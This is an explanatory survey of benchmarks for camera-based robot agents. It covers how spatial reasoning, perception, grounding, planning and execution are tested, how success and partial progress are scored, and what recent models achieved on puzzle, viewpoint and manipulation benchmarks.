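# Testing whether agents that see through a camera can reason about space and act on it

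## What it means to act from camera images

A vision-based agent chooses actions from camera images, without access to the true positions of objects. Most such agents control real or simulated robot arms, and they work mostly on tabletops, where they pick up, stack, and sort objects or fit one into another. A benchmark for these agents is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed rule for judging each attempt. Researchers need one because a video of a single success doesn't show how often the robot succeeds or what goes wrong when it fails.

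Suppose five identical blocks stand in a row on a table, with a cup some distance away, and an agent is told to pick up the second block from the left and place it behind the cup. This takes little dexterity, but because the blocks look alike, the agent cannot identify the target by colour or shape and has to work from position. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmark scenes built on the same principle, with similar or identical objects and relations such as "to the left of" and "behind".

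### The loop from image to motion

The agent receives images and chooses an action, the arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again. The agent's policy is whatever maps the observations so far to the next action. It may be a small neural network or a very large language model.

Camera set-ups are fairly similar across benchmarks. *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses a stereo pair over the robot's shoulder and one more camera on its wrist. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed head camera and a camera on each of two wrists. Actions vary more. In *RLBench*, the agent can command the positions, speeds or torques of the arm's joints, or it can command the end-effector, the gripper at the end of the arm.

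*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full control loop for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On each turn, the model receives three colour images, the measured positions of both grippers, and the number of steps left in the attempt, and it responds with a motion target. Ordinary software then checks whether the arm can reach the target. If so, the software computes a path and moves the arm along it, and the next images arrive with a note of how far the gripper ended up from the target. If the arm can't reach the target, it stays still and the model gets an error message.

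A good attempt at the block task might take about ten turns. The agent moves above the row, shifts over the second block, moves down, closes the fingers, lifts, checks that the block came along, carries it past the cup, moves down, opens the fingers and checks again. The checks matter because an agent that computed the entire movement from the first image and carried it out without looking again could not notice that a finger had nudged the block two centimetres to the right.

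### What an image leaves out

A camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor, where an object of width *w* at distance *Z* covers a width of roughly *f·w/Z*, with *f* the focal length of the lens. So a 4-centimetre block half a metre away and an 8-centimetre block a metre away appear the same size in the image. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (2014) states that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image, and that overall scale is a major part of the ambiguity. Perspective, shading and the way near objects cover far ones help narrow the possibilities, and modern networks learn such cues from large collections of images.

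How much depth information the agent needs depends on the step. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, in real units such as metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. Finding the second block from the left requires almost no depth information, because the order is visible in the image. Judging whether a block is behind the cup requires relative depth. Closing the fingers around a block requires metric depth, or a series of small corrections to make up for not having it. A second camera helps because the agent can match points between the two views and use geometry to calculate their distance, though five identical blocks make it easy to match the wrong points.

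Then there is whatever stands behind something else. Seen from the front, the spot behind the cup is exactly the part of the table that the cup covers. The agent may be unable to see whether the spot is free, and after letting go it may be unable to see the block. Sometimes it can move a camera. In one attempt at inserting tubes into a rack, Zhang and colleagues watched GPT-6 Astra bring the other arm's wrist camera round to look at the rack, because the held tube was blocking the view. (Their instructions to the model had recommended using an idle camera this way, so the model did not invent the trick.)

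A still image also does not show velocity. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, give the example of the video game Pong. One frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling, and the right move for the paddle depends on that direction. On the table, a block that the gripper has just bumped may be sliding or at rest, and one frame can look the same either way.

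These gaps mean that two different situations can produce the same image and call for different actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) calls such situations "perceptually aliased". Suppose the camera shows an empty gripper, four blocks in the row, and the cup. The fifth block may be behind the cup, in which case the agent should stop, or it may have slipped out of the fingers and rolled out of view, in which case the agent should look for it. The agent can't tell which from this image alone. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots can handle such situations. In one task, an object disappears on a conveyor belt, and the robot must later pick a matching one from those that follow.

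This kind of problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. It is partially observable because the agent never receives the state *s*, only an observation *o* drawn from a distribution that depends on *s*. For the block task, *s* would hold the position and speed of every block, the cup and the arm, while *o* is the set of camera images plus the robot's own joint readings. The ideal agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen and done. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes updating the belief in two steps, first predicting how the last action changed the state and then correcting that prediction with the new observation. An agent that saw its gripper open behind the cup would give most of the probability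 to states where the block is behind the cup, even with the block out of sight.

Exact calculation with beliefs quickly becomes infeasible, so real agents use approximations. One is to feed the policy the last few frames at once. Another is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Hausknecht and Stone showed that such a network could play Pong from single frames even when half of them were blank. A language model can also reread its own notes. The set-up of Zhang and colleagues keeps the text of every past turn but only the two most recent sets of images, so a written note may be the model's only record that the block went behind the cup.

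### Five kinds of agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from reward. It acts, receives a number, and adjusts its policy to collect a larger total. In model-based reinforcement learning, it also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of this kind called Dreamer. Its world model compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts future latent states and rewards. A critic network estimates how good those predicted states are, and an actor network learns which actions lead to the good ones. The actor trains on predicted sequences, and in the real task it chooses actions without searching ahead. For the block task, a tester might give a reward of 1 when the correct block stands behind the cup and 0 otherwise,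 then let the agent make many attempts. The agent gets no explanation of "second from the left". If the instruction never changes, it only has to discover which of the five positions in the row earns the reward.

In model-predictive control (MPC), the agent searches for a plan at the moment of action. It uses a model to predict the results of many candidate action sequences, carries out the start of the best one, looks again and replans. The number of steps it predicts ahead is the rollout horizon. The agents in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and *RoboJEPA* (2026) are given their goal as a picture, and the best sequence is the one whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture in the network's internal features. For pick-and-place, V-JEPA 2 gets three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final scene. Using such pictures for the block task would cause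 two problems. Whoever takes the first photograph has already chosen the block, so the agent no longer has to interpret "second from the left". A final photograph taken from the front may also not show the block, because the cup hides it.

MPC and model-based reinforcement learning overlap. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) counts as both because it learns its world model partly from reward and then plans with that model at every step.

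A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. In chain-of-thought reasoning, it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In an example from *Action-Sketcher* (2026), a model stacking coloured blocks describes the scene, notes that it has already picked up the green block, names the next sub-task, and estimates the pixel coordinates of the gripped block and the one below. On the block task, a VLM might list five blocks with their horizontal positions, sort them, select the second, and write "grasp this one, then carry it to the far side of the cup". A separate component, such as a learned policy or a set of programmed skills, has to turn this written plan into motion.

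Vision-language-action models (VLAs) close that gap. They are VLMs trained further on robot data until they produce robot actions, typically a short chunk at a time. Given the images and the instruction, a VLA would start moving towards a block, usually without writing down a count. How it uses the instruction depends heavily on its training examples. If the demonstrations always used the second block, the model could learn to go to that spot and ignore the instruction. Guo and colleagues designed their training scenes to discourage this shortcut by using the same scene for many different instructions.

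In direct control, a general-purpose model produces the numerical motion targets itself. Zhang and colleagues require that no learned policy sit between the model and the robot, and that the model get no training for the robot or the task. Software may still convert a gripper position into joint angles, because that is only geometry. For the block task, the model would have to use colour images alone to produce a target such as *x* = −0.12, *y* = −0.30, *z* = 0.90 in metres, with the gripper open. It would then use the reported error and new images to produce the next target.

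### Four ways to fail the block task

Perception means working out from the images which objects are present, where they are and how they move. Suppose an agent has to pick up the second block in a row of five, but the first two blocks touch and it mistakes them for one long block. It then counts four blocks and picks up the third block instead of the second.

Grounding means tying a word, a relation or a plan step to the right thing in the actual scene. Here the agent has located all five blocks correctly but ties "second from the left" to the wrong one, for instance by counting from the right. A tester should check that the instruction is clear before blaming the agent. If the camera faces the robot, the robot's left is the right-hand side of the image, so "left" is ambiguous unless the instruction specifies a viewpoint. "Behind the cup" is also imprecise. *Point What You Mean* (2025) observes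 that language alone cannot fully specify a place on an open tabletop, so the benchmark has to fix a viewpoint and draw a region on the table.

Planning is choosing an order of actions that reaches the goal, given a correct account of the scene. If the blocks stand so close together that the gripper's fingers do not fit between them, a workable plan is to slide the first block aside and then grasp the second. An agent that has every position right and has picked out the correct block still fails at planning if it tries to grasp the second block without first moving the other.

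The remaining step is execution, which means carrying out the intended motion, including grasping, aligning and avoiding collisions. The agent has the right block and a sound plan, but it lifts the block too little and knocks over the cup on the way past. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure in a tower-building task, where GPT-6 Astra knocked down the tower while reaching for the next block.

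These categories describe what went wrong on the table, and they don't necessarily match separate parts inside the agent. James and colleagues place robot systems on a spectrum from modular ones, which have distinct components for recognising objects, estimating their state and planning, to end-to-end ones, in which a single network turns images into motor commands. In a modular system, an engineer can check how many blocks the recognition component found, but an end-to-end network has no separate component to check. The outcome alone is often ambiguous too. A gripper holding the third block could result from either the perception error or a miscount, and telling them apart takes a controlled experiment.

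### Success rate and partial progress

The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the benchmark's full goal condition. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) defines it as an average in which each attempt counts 1 if it achieves the complete objective and 0 otherwise. The rate therefore depends on how the goal condition is defined. Huang and colleagues count an object as delivered only once the gripper has released it and it rests on the target, so a block still hanging from the gripper's fingers does not count. The goal condition for the block task would probably also require the cup to be still standing.

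A success rate counts an agent that never finds the blocks the same as one that drops the right block a centimetre short. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (2025) cites a pancake-serving policy with a 17% success rate that completed its first two sub-goals every time and failed only when putting the pancake on the plate. So most recent benchmarks add a partial-progress score. The simplest version, which MAGMA-Bench calls goal completion, is the share of required sub-goals that the agent reached. *RoboChallenge* (2025) gives points for each stage and takes off half a point for every retry, so an attempt that succeeds after several retries can score below one that fails without any.

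Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *VLABench*, also give credit for choosing correctly. Their progress score is

PS = 0.2 × (correct choices ÷ required choices) + 0.8 × (completed sub-steps ÷ all sub-steps).

Suppose the block task has two choices, the block and the cup, and four sub-steps: grasp, lift, carry, and release behind the cup. An agent that carries the right block to the right place but fails the release scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.8. An agent that completes every sub-step with the wrong block gets 0.1 for its one correct choice, the cup. Its score stays at 0.1 if the sub-steps count only for the correct block, but rises to 0.9 if the scoring program accepts any block. That is higher than the score of the agent that understood the instruction, although both agents have a success rate of zero.

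## Choosing tasks that require spatial reasoning

Even when the scoring is right, a badly chosen task can reward an agent that ignored the instruction. Suppose an agent is told to reach for the second block from the left, which is always red, while the other four are blue. The agent can succeed every time by reaching for red, so a perfect success rate doesn't show whether it can find the second block in a row. Before running a test, a tester has to work out what each task demands, what it leaves untested and how an agent might succeed without the spatial reasoning it is meant to test.

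### Kinds of task

Grid and sliding puzzles are the simplest to run. The agent moves pieces one cell at a time until they form a target pattern. Sliding Puzzles Gym and PUZZLES provide such puzzles for reinforcement learning. The plans can be long, because a piece often has to move away from its destination before it can reach it. A search program can find the shortest solution, so the tester can count the agent's unnecessary moves. But every piece lands exactly on a cell, so the agent doesn't have to estimate metric depth or grasp objects. Once it has correctly converted the picture into a small grid of symbols, it can solve the puzzle without images.

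Some puzzles are hard to solve by this kind of copying. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from toy bricks and mechanical puzzles, includes an opaque three-dimensional maze that the agent can turn into 24 orientations. None of the nine models that finished a run on the hardest version solved it.

Interlocking and packing puzzles add solid geometry. In a burr puzzle, also known as a Kongming or Luban lock, notched bars hold one another in place, and the agent has to find which bar can move first and in what direction. In a packing puzzle, the agent must fill a box with irregular blocks, leaving no gaps. *From Perception to Action* (Wu, Song et al., 2026) combines the two in a benchmark called CHAIN. Both kinds of puzzle test whether an agent can foresee what a move will make impossible later. They often don't test grasping, because the simulator moves the piece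 the agent chooses.

Arranging objects by relation, such as placing the second block behind the cup, mainly tests grounding. The plan is short and any spot within the marked region counts, so an agent can be off by a few centimetres and still succeed. Testers who care about metric accuracy should add stacking or insertion tasks, where a small error causes failure.

In other tasks, the first image does not contain the answer, so the agent has to move a camera before it moves anything else. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) lets the model choose its viewpoint and then command the arm in millimetres. *Seeing What Execution Needs* (Jian and Xu, 2026) tests only the choice of view. The agent picks images, and a scripted skill does all the moving. This rules out clumsy control by the agent as a cause of failure, but it also leaves the agent's control untested.

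In a memory task, the agent can no longer see the answer, though it was visible earlier. RoboDojo's conveyor task is one example, and RoboMME is a suite of memory tasks. *Chain Of Interaction Benchmark (COIN)* (2026) includes searches, such as finding an apple and a plate in a cabinet and putting both on the table. An agent that forgets where it has looked may look there again. A quick way to check whether a task needs memory is to show a person only the latest image. If the person can reliably pick the right action, the task does not need memory.

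Broad manipulation suites such as RLBench cover many skills at once. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 410 environments, from the Tower of Hanoi to household chores. Such suites measure the breadth of an agent's abilities, but weak grasping alone can lower the agent's average score, so they are a poor first choice for testing spatial reasoning specifically.

| Benchmark | What the agent sees | What it can do | What counts as success | Human or oracle ceiling |
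|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIN (Wu and colleagues) | Several views, plus a list matching colours to pieces | Pick a piece by colour, then rotate, insert or place it | Exact match to the target, or a box filled without gaps or overlaps | Two human experts solved the interlocking puzzles; no human success rate under the agents' step limit |
| VABench (Zhang and colleagues) | One image from a movable camera, the gripper's pose, and its own notes on a demonstration video | Move or turn the gripper by a stated amount, open or close it, move the camera | The simulator's goal check passes within the step budget | An expert run completed all 280 scenes |
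| Seeing What Execution Needs (Jian and Xu) | Images from 10 or 12 candidate views | Choose views; a scripted skill then acts | The final simulator state meets hidden conditions | A reference selector reached 98.8% and 98.9% in the two main tests |
| Embodied Playground (Chen and colleagues) | Camera images and joint readings; at the highest access level, also object positions | Write code that commands the robot | The goal, the task rules and the physical checks all hold | No overall figure; each selected launcher scene has a recorded success |
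| SpaceAct (Shi and colleagues) | Images from a movable camera, with rulers in the scene | Metric moves and turns, puzzle moves, camera moves | Task-specific checks, with collision and stability rules where they apply | A reference solver completed all 38 of the 44 main instances that it covered |

The ceilings in the last column need careful reading because a solver that has the true state shows only that a task is physically possible, not that the camera images contain enough information to do it. To show that the images are sufficient, the tester needs a person or a program restricted to the same images. Jian and Xu come closest to such a test. Their reference selector normally relies on a description of what each camera covers. When they replaced this description with scores that a small trained classifier computed from the images, success stayed at 98.5% and 98.9%.

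### Passing without spatial reasoning

Using identical objects, as RoboFollow does, prevents an agent from finding the right one by its colour. With five identical blocks, an agent that picks at random is right 20% of the time, which gives the tester a baseline. Any text the agent receives must not distinguish the objects either. If it lists the blocks from left to right, the agent can count along the list and ignore the picture. In CHAIN, Wu and colleagues deliberately gave every piece its own colour. This makes it easy for the agent to say which piece it means, but CHAIN therefore does not test whether an agent can tell similar pieces apart.

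A fixed layout lets an agent repeat a movement that worked before. Shuffling the layout helps only if it changes the movement required, so shifting every block by a few millimetres does little when the target is always in the same place. Embodied Playground runs each task under four conditions. These differ only in lighting for the Rubik's cubes, the interlocking locks and most of the household tasks, so a single movement could in principle succeed in all four. Chen and colleagues clear the agent's memory between attempts, which should stop it from reusing a movement. Four successes on such a task are still weaker evidence of spatial reasoning than four successes on reshuffled scenes.

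Privileged state leaks when the agent receives information that only the simulator should have. Sometimes this is deliberate. Zhang and colleagues point out, for example, that the manipulation part of EmbodiedBench gives the model three-dimensional coordinates. Their own benchmark withholds object positions, depth, object outlines, contact signals and camera calibration. Feedback can also reveal more than the tester intended. In one of SpaceAct's harder settings, Shi and colleagues shorten the message after a blocked action to "stopped early".

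A model can also use general knowledge to complete a task without reasoning about space. According to Shi and colleagues, success rates on EmbodiedBench's household tasks barely change when the model gets no images, because common sense about households is enough to plan the tasks. Running the tasks without images is a quick and easy way to detect this problem.

The most useful controls change one thing and keep the rest the same. Jian and Xu kept the same coffee machine and changed only the command, which could be to tamp, insert, place, serve or grind. A selector that ignored the command succeeded in 98.7% of the serving cases and in none of the others. Its average was 19.7%, almost exactly the 20% expected from an agent that always does the same thing. A tester can apply this method to the block task by using each layout five times, once for each position in the row. An agent that ignores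 the instruction then cannot be expected to average more than 20%.

Jian and Xu also removed the images, and success fell to zero. When they instead shuffled the image-based scores among the candidate views, success fell from 98.5% to 14.9% in one test and from 98.9% to 11.4% in the other. Choosing views at random gives 11.1% and 4.7%, so the selector had lost nearly all its advantage over random choice.

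Testing an agent that acts at random also shows how many tasks can be solved by luck. In SpaceAct, an agent that picked valid actions at random solved 6.8% of the 44 main instances, the same share as the two weakest models. Shi and colleagues also locked the camera in tasks where objects hide one another. The average score of the three strongest models fell from 58.3 to 37.8 out of 100, which is good evidence that being able to look around helps in these tasks.

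### Results on interlocking and packing puzzles

CHAIN has 109 levels. In 32 of them, the agent assembles or takes apart an interlocking puzzle, ranging from six-piece locks to designs with more than thirty parts. In the other 77, it packs blocks into a box. Wu and colleagues set the difficulty by timing human experts. A level is easy if the experts averaged under 5 minutes and hard if they averaged over 15. The agent has 30 to 60 steps, far more than the shortest solution needs, and sees new images after every move.

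Of 16 VLMs tested in early 2026, the best, GPT-5.2, solved 25 levels (22.9%), Gemini 3 Pro solved 21 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 17. GPT-5.2 packed all 10 easy boxes, 11 of the 20 medium ones and 3 of the 47 hard ones. It solved one of the 32 interlocking puzzles, and no other model solved more than one. Hard boxes make up 43% of the benchmark, so the overall score depends heavily on how many the designers chose to include. Small gaps between models mean little, since Kimi K2.5 packed 15 boxes in the main test but the equivalent of 12 in the single-attempt result of a follow-up experiment.

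On the interlocking puzzles, models rarely found the first move that unlocks the structure, even when a reference showed part of the inside. Instead, they tried one piece after another. In packing, most models placed the easy blocks early and then were left with scattered gaps that the remaining blocks could not fill. In one failed attempt, the model began by standing a tall column in the box. It had to place later blocks around the column, and although every placement was legal, the last piece did not fit.

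Wu and colleagues also had three of the models write out a solution from a single image. GPT-5.2's packing score dropped from 31.2% to 9.1%, and none of the three solved an interlocking puzzle. The models lost the extra camera angles as well as the feedback, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. In another test, five video-generation models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, had to show a lock coming apart. None produced a valid sequence, even for a lock of two beams. Some pulled beams through each other, and others distorted, merged or invented parts.

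All these scores predate the models of autumn 2026. The closest newer evidence is from SpaceAct, where Shi and colleagues ran ten models once on each of 44 instances. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of them, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%, while the other seven models averaged 25.6%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved six of the seven discrete puzzles, which include a burr puzzle. Opus 5.5 also solved three of the four assembly and packing instances, and GPT-6 Astra solved all four.

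SpaceAct tests newer models than CHAIN, but it also puts rulers in the scene, allows 100 turns of up to five actions each, and shows the notches of its burr puzzle on a blueprint. Its groups of instances are also very small. Still, the results make it risky to quote CHAIN's near-zero puzzle scores as a description of current models. Moving a solid shape through tight openings without a collision separated the models more clearly. Opus 5.5 solved 10 of 11 such instances and GPT-6 Astra solved 7, while seven of the ten models solved 3 or fewer.

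### Choosing where to look

VABench simulates a robot with one or two arms. It has 14 task families, from grasping a bottle to passing an object between the arms, with 20 fixed scenes in each. The model first looks at frames from a video of a successful attempt, which contains no coordinates, and writes a summary of the procedure. It then has to apply the procedure to a new scene. On each turn, it can move the camera or specify a motion of 1 to 100 millimetres or a rotation of 1 to 90 degrees. Both kinds of action use up the same step budget, so moving the camera leaves fewer steps for moving the robot.

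Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models three times each. Qwen3.8-max averaged 53.9%, Claude Opus 5 52.9% and GPT-5.6-sol 51.6%, which are too close to rank. The fourth-best model scored 23.1%, and the rest scored 15% or less. Two-armed tasks were much harder, and the best score on them was 22.2%. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Annotators reviewed one full run of each model and found that the top three models located the target in every attempt. These models scored lower, between 70% and 79%, on the spatial relation between robot and object. Correcting an error during the movement was harder still. Qwen3.8-max succeeded in 46.7% of the attempts that had an error to correct, and Opus 5 in 32.4%.

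To test whether choosing the view matters, Zhang and colleagues took away camera control and supplied five fixed views at every step. Qwen3.8-max's score fell from 57.5% to 27.9%, and the three other models in the comparison also scored lower. The score for placing a cube in a bowl fell from 85% to 5%, while scores on grasping tasks fell far less. These drops occurred even though the fixed views gave the model more images per step. Camera control also let a model zoom in and make small adjustments, which it could not do with fixed views. Some of the gain from camera control may therefore come from closer views and some from having fewer images to combine.

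Models also did worse with new objects and layouts. In seven of the one-armed families, the testers changed the shape of an object, the container or the layout, and the models reused their old summaries. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 80.0% on the standard scenes to 47.9% on the changed ones, while Qwen3.8-max fell only from 77.9% to 67.9%, so two models that had scored about the same ended up 20 points apart.

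No model completed the longest task, putting five objects in a basket. Qwen3.8-max placed 61 of 100 objects over 20 attempts. If each placement succeeded independently 61% of the time, all five would succeed in about 8% of attempts, and the chance of no complete success in 20 attempts would be roughly one in six. So ordinary placement errors could explain the result without any special weakness in long tasks.

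The written summaries strongly affected performance. On three tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 73.3% of the time with its own summary and 21.7% with Qwen3.8-max's, which left many details implicit. Opus 5's more explicit summary raised the scores of the other four models in the comparison by 7.5 points on average. A VABench score therefore partly measures how well a model writes instructions for itself.

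Jian and Xu remove most of these complications by testing only the choice of view. Their benchmark has 1,080 simulated cases, 360 each for a coffee workstation, a drawer or cabinet, and a microwave. The right view depends on the command. To place a cup, the robot needs to see how the cup lines up with the spout, but to grind coffee, it needs to see the hopper, the chute and the container below. After the agent chooses its views, a scripted skill runs, and a program checks the final state against conditions that the agent never sees.

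The reference selector follows a fixed rule, listing the facts the command requires and picking the views that should reveal the missing ones. It succeeded in 98.8% of coffee cases with five views, and in 98.9% of cases with three views in the test that changes only the command. When it initially chose only one view, its success rate fell to 19.0% and 58.6%, respectively.

Seven VLMs saw all twelve candidate images for each of 1,500 coffee cases and had to choose three. Their success rates ranged from 26.0% for Sonar Pro to 42.9% for Grok 4.3. Several did almost perfectly on tamping and placing, where the relevant parts are large, but missed the small or half-hidden parts that matter for inserting, serving and grinding. The 56-point gap between the best model and the selector is not a fair measure of the models' vision, because the selector had the designers' list of what each command requires,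 while the models had only the command and the images. A model could recognise every part and still fail because it selected for different parts than those on the list.

### Long tasks with physical contact

The tasks in Embodied Playground require both long plans and contact between solid objects. For their evaluation, Chen and colleagues selected 100 of the 410 environments and ran each under four conditions, with up to two attempts per condition. The agent writes Python programs that read observations and send commands to the robot. A separate program checks the goal, the task rules and the physics. In the Tower of Hanoi, every move must be legal and the finished tower must stay stable for one second.

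The table shows how many conditions each model solved within two attempts.

| Suite | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (hitting targets with projectiles) | 34 | 35 of 136 (26%) | 36 of 136 (26%) |
| Tower (Tower of Hanoi) | 21 | 35 of 84 (42%) | 55 of 84 (65%) |
| Lock (interlocking puzzles) | 16 | 9 of 64 (14%) | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| Cube (Rubik's and pocket cubes) | 12 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
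| Home (household tasks) | 17 | 11 of 68 (16%) | 17 of 68 (25%) |

The overall scores weight each suite equally. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.8% on first attempts and 19.9% within two, and Chen and colleagues report 29.2% and 35.9% for Opus 5.5. The Opus 5.5 figures are inconsistent. Every task has four conditions, so a suite's score should equal the share of conditions solved, as it does for GPT-6 Astra. For Opus 5.5, the reported Lock score is 45.6%, but the share calculated from the counts is 31%. Using the same counts, its overall score within two attempts would be 31.7%, which is still higher than GPT-6 Astra's but by a smaller margin than reported.

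Many of GPT-6 Astra's failures involved contact or mechanisms. In Lock, 97 of its 115 failed attempts involved a contact violation, and in Cube, 64 of 94 broke a constraint of the mechanism. In the Tower suite, it solved 50% of the conditions that vary the length of the plan and 69% of those that vary the physical board, but only 9% of those with a multi-fingered robot hand. Since the underlying puzzle is the same, this suggests that moving the rings was harder than planning the moves, although the three groups do not use matched boards. It solved none of the bookshelf tasks and none of the long household sequences.

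These results provide little evidence about spatial reasoning from camera images, because Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra privileged access to simulator data such as object positions. In an audit, they also found that 574 of its 645 failed attempts (89%) involved rules or thresholds that the agent had not been fully told. In Lock, for example, the agent did not know how much forbidden contact would end an attempt. Some of the 574 attempts might have failed anyway. To find out how many, the researchers would have to rerun the tasks with every threshold disclosed. To test spatial reasoning from images, they would also have to withhold the object positions.

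## Setting the conditions of the test

Besides access to object positions, a tester has to set the cameras, the format of the agent's commands, the help it gets in advance and the number of steps it may take. Any of these conditions can change the score on the same tasks. On BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household chores, GPT-6 Astra completed 1% of the tasks when it had to command joint angles and 37% when it could command gripper positions. Both figures come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, October 2026), a study of the model on twelve benchmarks.

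### What the agent sees

Models that score about the same on clean images can score very differently on poor ones. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models simple instruction-following tasks from the RoboColiseum benchmark, then repeated the tasks with dropped camera frames, covered lenses and image noise. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial progress, GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 0.96 to 0.18, GPT-6 Astra from 0.99 to 0.68, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.97 to 0.76. Moving the cameras lowered the scores by 0.10 to 0.20.

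Two agents on the same benchmark may also get images of different resolutions. Cai and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra inspect the scene at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels on *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The benchmark's standard images are 256 × 256, so a policy that uses them gets a sixteenth as many pixels.

A depth sensor supplies the metric distances that a single colour image lacks. When Huang and colleagues removed GPT-6 Astra's noisy depth readings, it completed 8 of 10 tasks instead of 9 and needed 21.0 decisions per task instead of 16.7. They ran each task only once, so one extra failure is weak evidence that the success rate fell. On a real robot, though, the model repeatedly missed grasps when trying to fold a towel from colour images alone, and succeeded once it had depth.

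Added software can also give a model the true positions of objects. LIBERO-Long++ and LIBERO-Ultra-Long chain several tabletop skills, and for these tests Cai and colleagues used an adapter to pass the model the poses of individual objects. The model's scores of 97.5% and 82.2% are therefore weak evidence that it can locate objects from images.

### How the agent acts

When an agent commands the gripper, software works out the joint angles. An agent that commands the joint angles has to do this geometry itself, so it may fail even when it understands the scene.

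Cai and colleagues compared command formats on RoboDojo's 42 tasks, with three attempts per task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 15.6% with absolute gripper targets, 18.1% with relative commands that give a direction and a distance, and 9.7% with joint angles. They also varied the number of motions per decision, and success was 11.4% when the model had to commit to four at a time and 20.0% when it could choose between one and four. With only 126 attempts per setting, many of these differences could be due to chance.

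It could not account for the much larger gap on BEHAVIOR, but Cai and colleagues had to change the benchmark's default arm controller to allow gripper commands. The best published entry scored 14.8%, and unless it used the same controller, part of GPT-6 Astra's lead over it may come from the interface. On easier tasks, the command format may hardly matter. Huang and colleagues recorded 8 successes in 10 with joint commands and 9 in 10 with gripper commands. Tasks took 20 minutes each with joint commands and 33 with gripper commands.

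A supplied skill such as "grasp" does part of the task for the agent. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a pair of real robot hands, it failed all three attempts in which it had to write its own grasping code. With scripts written by a person, it grasped a toy in all three attempts.

Written hints can have a similar effect. In a pot-holding task, the model approached with badly aligned grippers until Huang and colleagues explained how to grasp the pot. It then took hold of both handles. Cai and colleagues saw the model keep reaching for a cup's handle, even from awkward positions, unless the prompt named another place to grip. A tester has to leave out such advice to find out whether a model can choose a grasp, but can safely include it when testing only whether the model can carry one out.

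Even routine information given to the agent affects the result. Without the gripper's dimensions and some advice on contact, GPT-6 Astra completed 7 of Huang and colleagues' 10 tasks instead of 9 and needed three times as many decisions. Without a record of its earlier decisions, it put a block in a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

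### Demonstrations and extra steps

Learned policies usually train on demonstrations, which are recordings of successful attempts. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same kind of material without retraining it. For each task, the model studied the benchmark's demonstrations and wrote a knowledge package, typically containing instructions, example motions, reference images, small Python programs and advice on recovering from mistakes. The researchers then froze the package. Every test attempt began in a fresh session with that package, so the model carried nothing over from earlier attempts. The researchers generally let attempts continue past the benchmark's official step limit, up to ten times that limit.

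| Benchmark | Attempts | Success at the official limit | Success at ten times the limit | Scene information beyond colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 210 | 27.6% | 81.9% | None |
| Bench2Dex | 78 | 25.6% | 61.5% | Camera calibration |
| DexJoCo | 55 | 78.2% | 87.3% | None |
| SIMPLE (tasks with complete results) | 80 | 96.3% | 98.8% | None |
| LIBERO-PRO | 800 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 3D positions of chosen pixels |
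| LIBERO-Long++ | 120 | 97.5% | 100% | Object poses |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | 90 | 82.2% | 98.9% | Object poses |
| BEHAVIOR | 100 | 37.0% | Not run | Depth images |

Three of the other four benchmarks test navigation. The fourth, RoboLab, has no training demonstrations, and the model scored 57.1% and 69.2% there without a package.

On RoboDojo, the larger budget raised the number of successes from 58 to 172 out of 210. The success rate on precision tasks, which include inserting a key and plugging in a charger, rose from 15.0% to 87.5%. On Bench2Dex, which tests robots with two dexterous hands, successes rose from 20 to 48 out of 78. The model often detected that an action had failed and tried something else, but the official limit had cut these corrections short. Extra steps did not help when the model caused damage it couldn't undo. In one attempt, a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid.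 The model stood it up and resumed pouring, but could no longer complete the task.

The "official limit" also differs between benchmarks. On LIBERO-Long++, it was 600 or 800 control steps. On LIBERO-PRO, which includes similar two-object tasks, it was 10,000 steps or 100 turns of the model, whichever came first. The higher limit may be one reason the model had so little left to gain on LIBERO-PRO from a larger budget.

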